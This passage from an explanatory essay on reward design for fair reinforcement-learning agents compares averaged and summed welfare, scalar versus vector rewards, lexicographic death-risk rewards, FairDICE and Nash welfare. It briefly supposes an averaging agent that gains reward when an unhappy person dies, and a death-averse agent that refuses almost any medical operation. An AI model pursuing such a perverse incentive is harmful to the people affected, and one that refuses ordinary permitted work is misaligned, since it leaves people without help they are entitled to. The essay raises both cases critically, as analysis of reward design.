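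The zero-at-death rule sometimes requires the agent to have memory. If nobody is ever born, the designer can fix the divisor in the formula at the size of the original population. But if the agent adds newborn people to its average, it has to remember how many of the people it has included have died. Otherwise it will divide by the number of people still alive, and will again gain reward when an unhappy person dies. An agent that adds up welfare without dividing doesn't need this memory, since a dead person's zero leaves the total unchanged.

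### One reward or several

Some researchers prefer to keep people's rewards separate. An agent with a vector-valued reward receives a list of numbers at each step, such as one for Ann and one for Bob, and uses a further rule to compare the resulting sets of totals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defends this approach against Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who had argued that maximising a single reward could account for all the abilities of intelligence.

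They argue in part that weighted sums cannot select some good compromises. Suppose three policies give Ann and Bob returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and at least one of the other policies scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. The worst-off rule and the square root both select it.

Vamplew and colleagues also see practical advantages in having the agent learn about each objective separately. The agent can adapt quickly when people change how they want to balance the objectives, and it can explain which objective it sacrificed and what would have happened under a different balance. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns a range of policies, selects the one that best fits its current balance of objectives, and carries it out. An overseer, either a person or an AI, then reviews the results and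 can change the balance. With human overseers, this would fit Hibbard's view that the final choice of values is a matter for politics.

Silver and his co-authors had anticipated some of this. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They also wrote that solutions to special problems, such as multi-objective learning, do not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answered that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

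For the gifts to Ann and Bob, one number per step was enough once the state included past gifts. A vector reward would also have required memory, since an agent that has just given a unit to Ann still has to know this to see that it is Bob's turn. This suggests that when a goal ranks histories and meets the first four conditions, the designer needs a richer state but not necessarily a reward with more than one number.

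Some ideas of fairness violate those conditions, and then memory is not enough. Suppose the agent has one kidney to give to Ann or Bob. Under a rule that maximises the expected welfare of whoever has the least, giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, but tossing a coin is better than either. This violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good options is no better than either one. A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the coin makes nobody better off in the end, but many people would still insist on it. To satisfy them with a single reward, the designer would have to reward the toss itself.

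*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, lives and convenience have no common measure for an agent that must never trade a life for any amount of convenience. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows how to represent such a goal. If any chance of one terrible outcome is worse than every safe alternative, the continuity axiom fails and a single number can't represent the agent's preferences. Two numbers are enough, because the agent can first minimise the chance of the terrible outcome and then use ordinary reward only to break ties.

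If the terrible outcome is someone's death, the agent would be even more cautious than one with a large penalty for causing death, and would refuse any operation that raised the patient's risk of dying. Almost every action changes someone's risk slightly, so ties would be rare and the second number would seldom matter. Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events do not affect preferences, so their agent's state would still need to include the promise.

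### Recent methods for training fair agents

Newer methods let designers choose between several of the rules Hibbard considered. *FairDICE* (2025) learns from existing data, without trying out new actions, and transforms each person's return, x, with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1

As α approaches 0, the agent maximises the sum of people's returns. At α = 0.5, the formula is twice the square root of each person's return, summed over everyone. As α grows without limit, the agent approaches the worst-off rule. The value α = 1 gives Nash welfare, which is equivalent to maximising the product of people's returns. If an agent applied this to welfare at each moment and counted the dead as zero, it would rank all outcomes equally after one death, because the product would always be zero. If it used lifetime returns, the welfare a dead person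 had received while alive would still count.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce many fair policies, so that users can choose between them afterwards. Their welfare formula sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight. One version of their method includes the rewards people have already received in the state, and another lets the agent act at random. They show that both changes can make policies fairer, and their methods gave fairer results than existing ones in tests in three domains.

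However, their formula applies to expected returns, so a random choice can score as fairer than its outcome. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets each of the two gifts, each person's expected return is one unit, which counts as perfect equality under the formula. But half the time, one of them receives both units and the other gets nothing.

None of these methods comes close to the scale Hibbard had in mind. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) proves that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even approximately and even in environments small enough to write out as a table. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) shows that the welfare an agent must lose while it learns to maximise Nash welfare can grow exponentially with the number of people. These are worst-case results,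 and the first paper also presents a learning method that beat weighted sums in experiments. But with billions of people, a designer would probably have to group them and track only each group's total, and the agent would then overlook a miserable person in a prosperous group.
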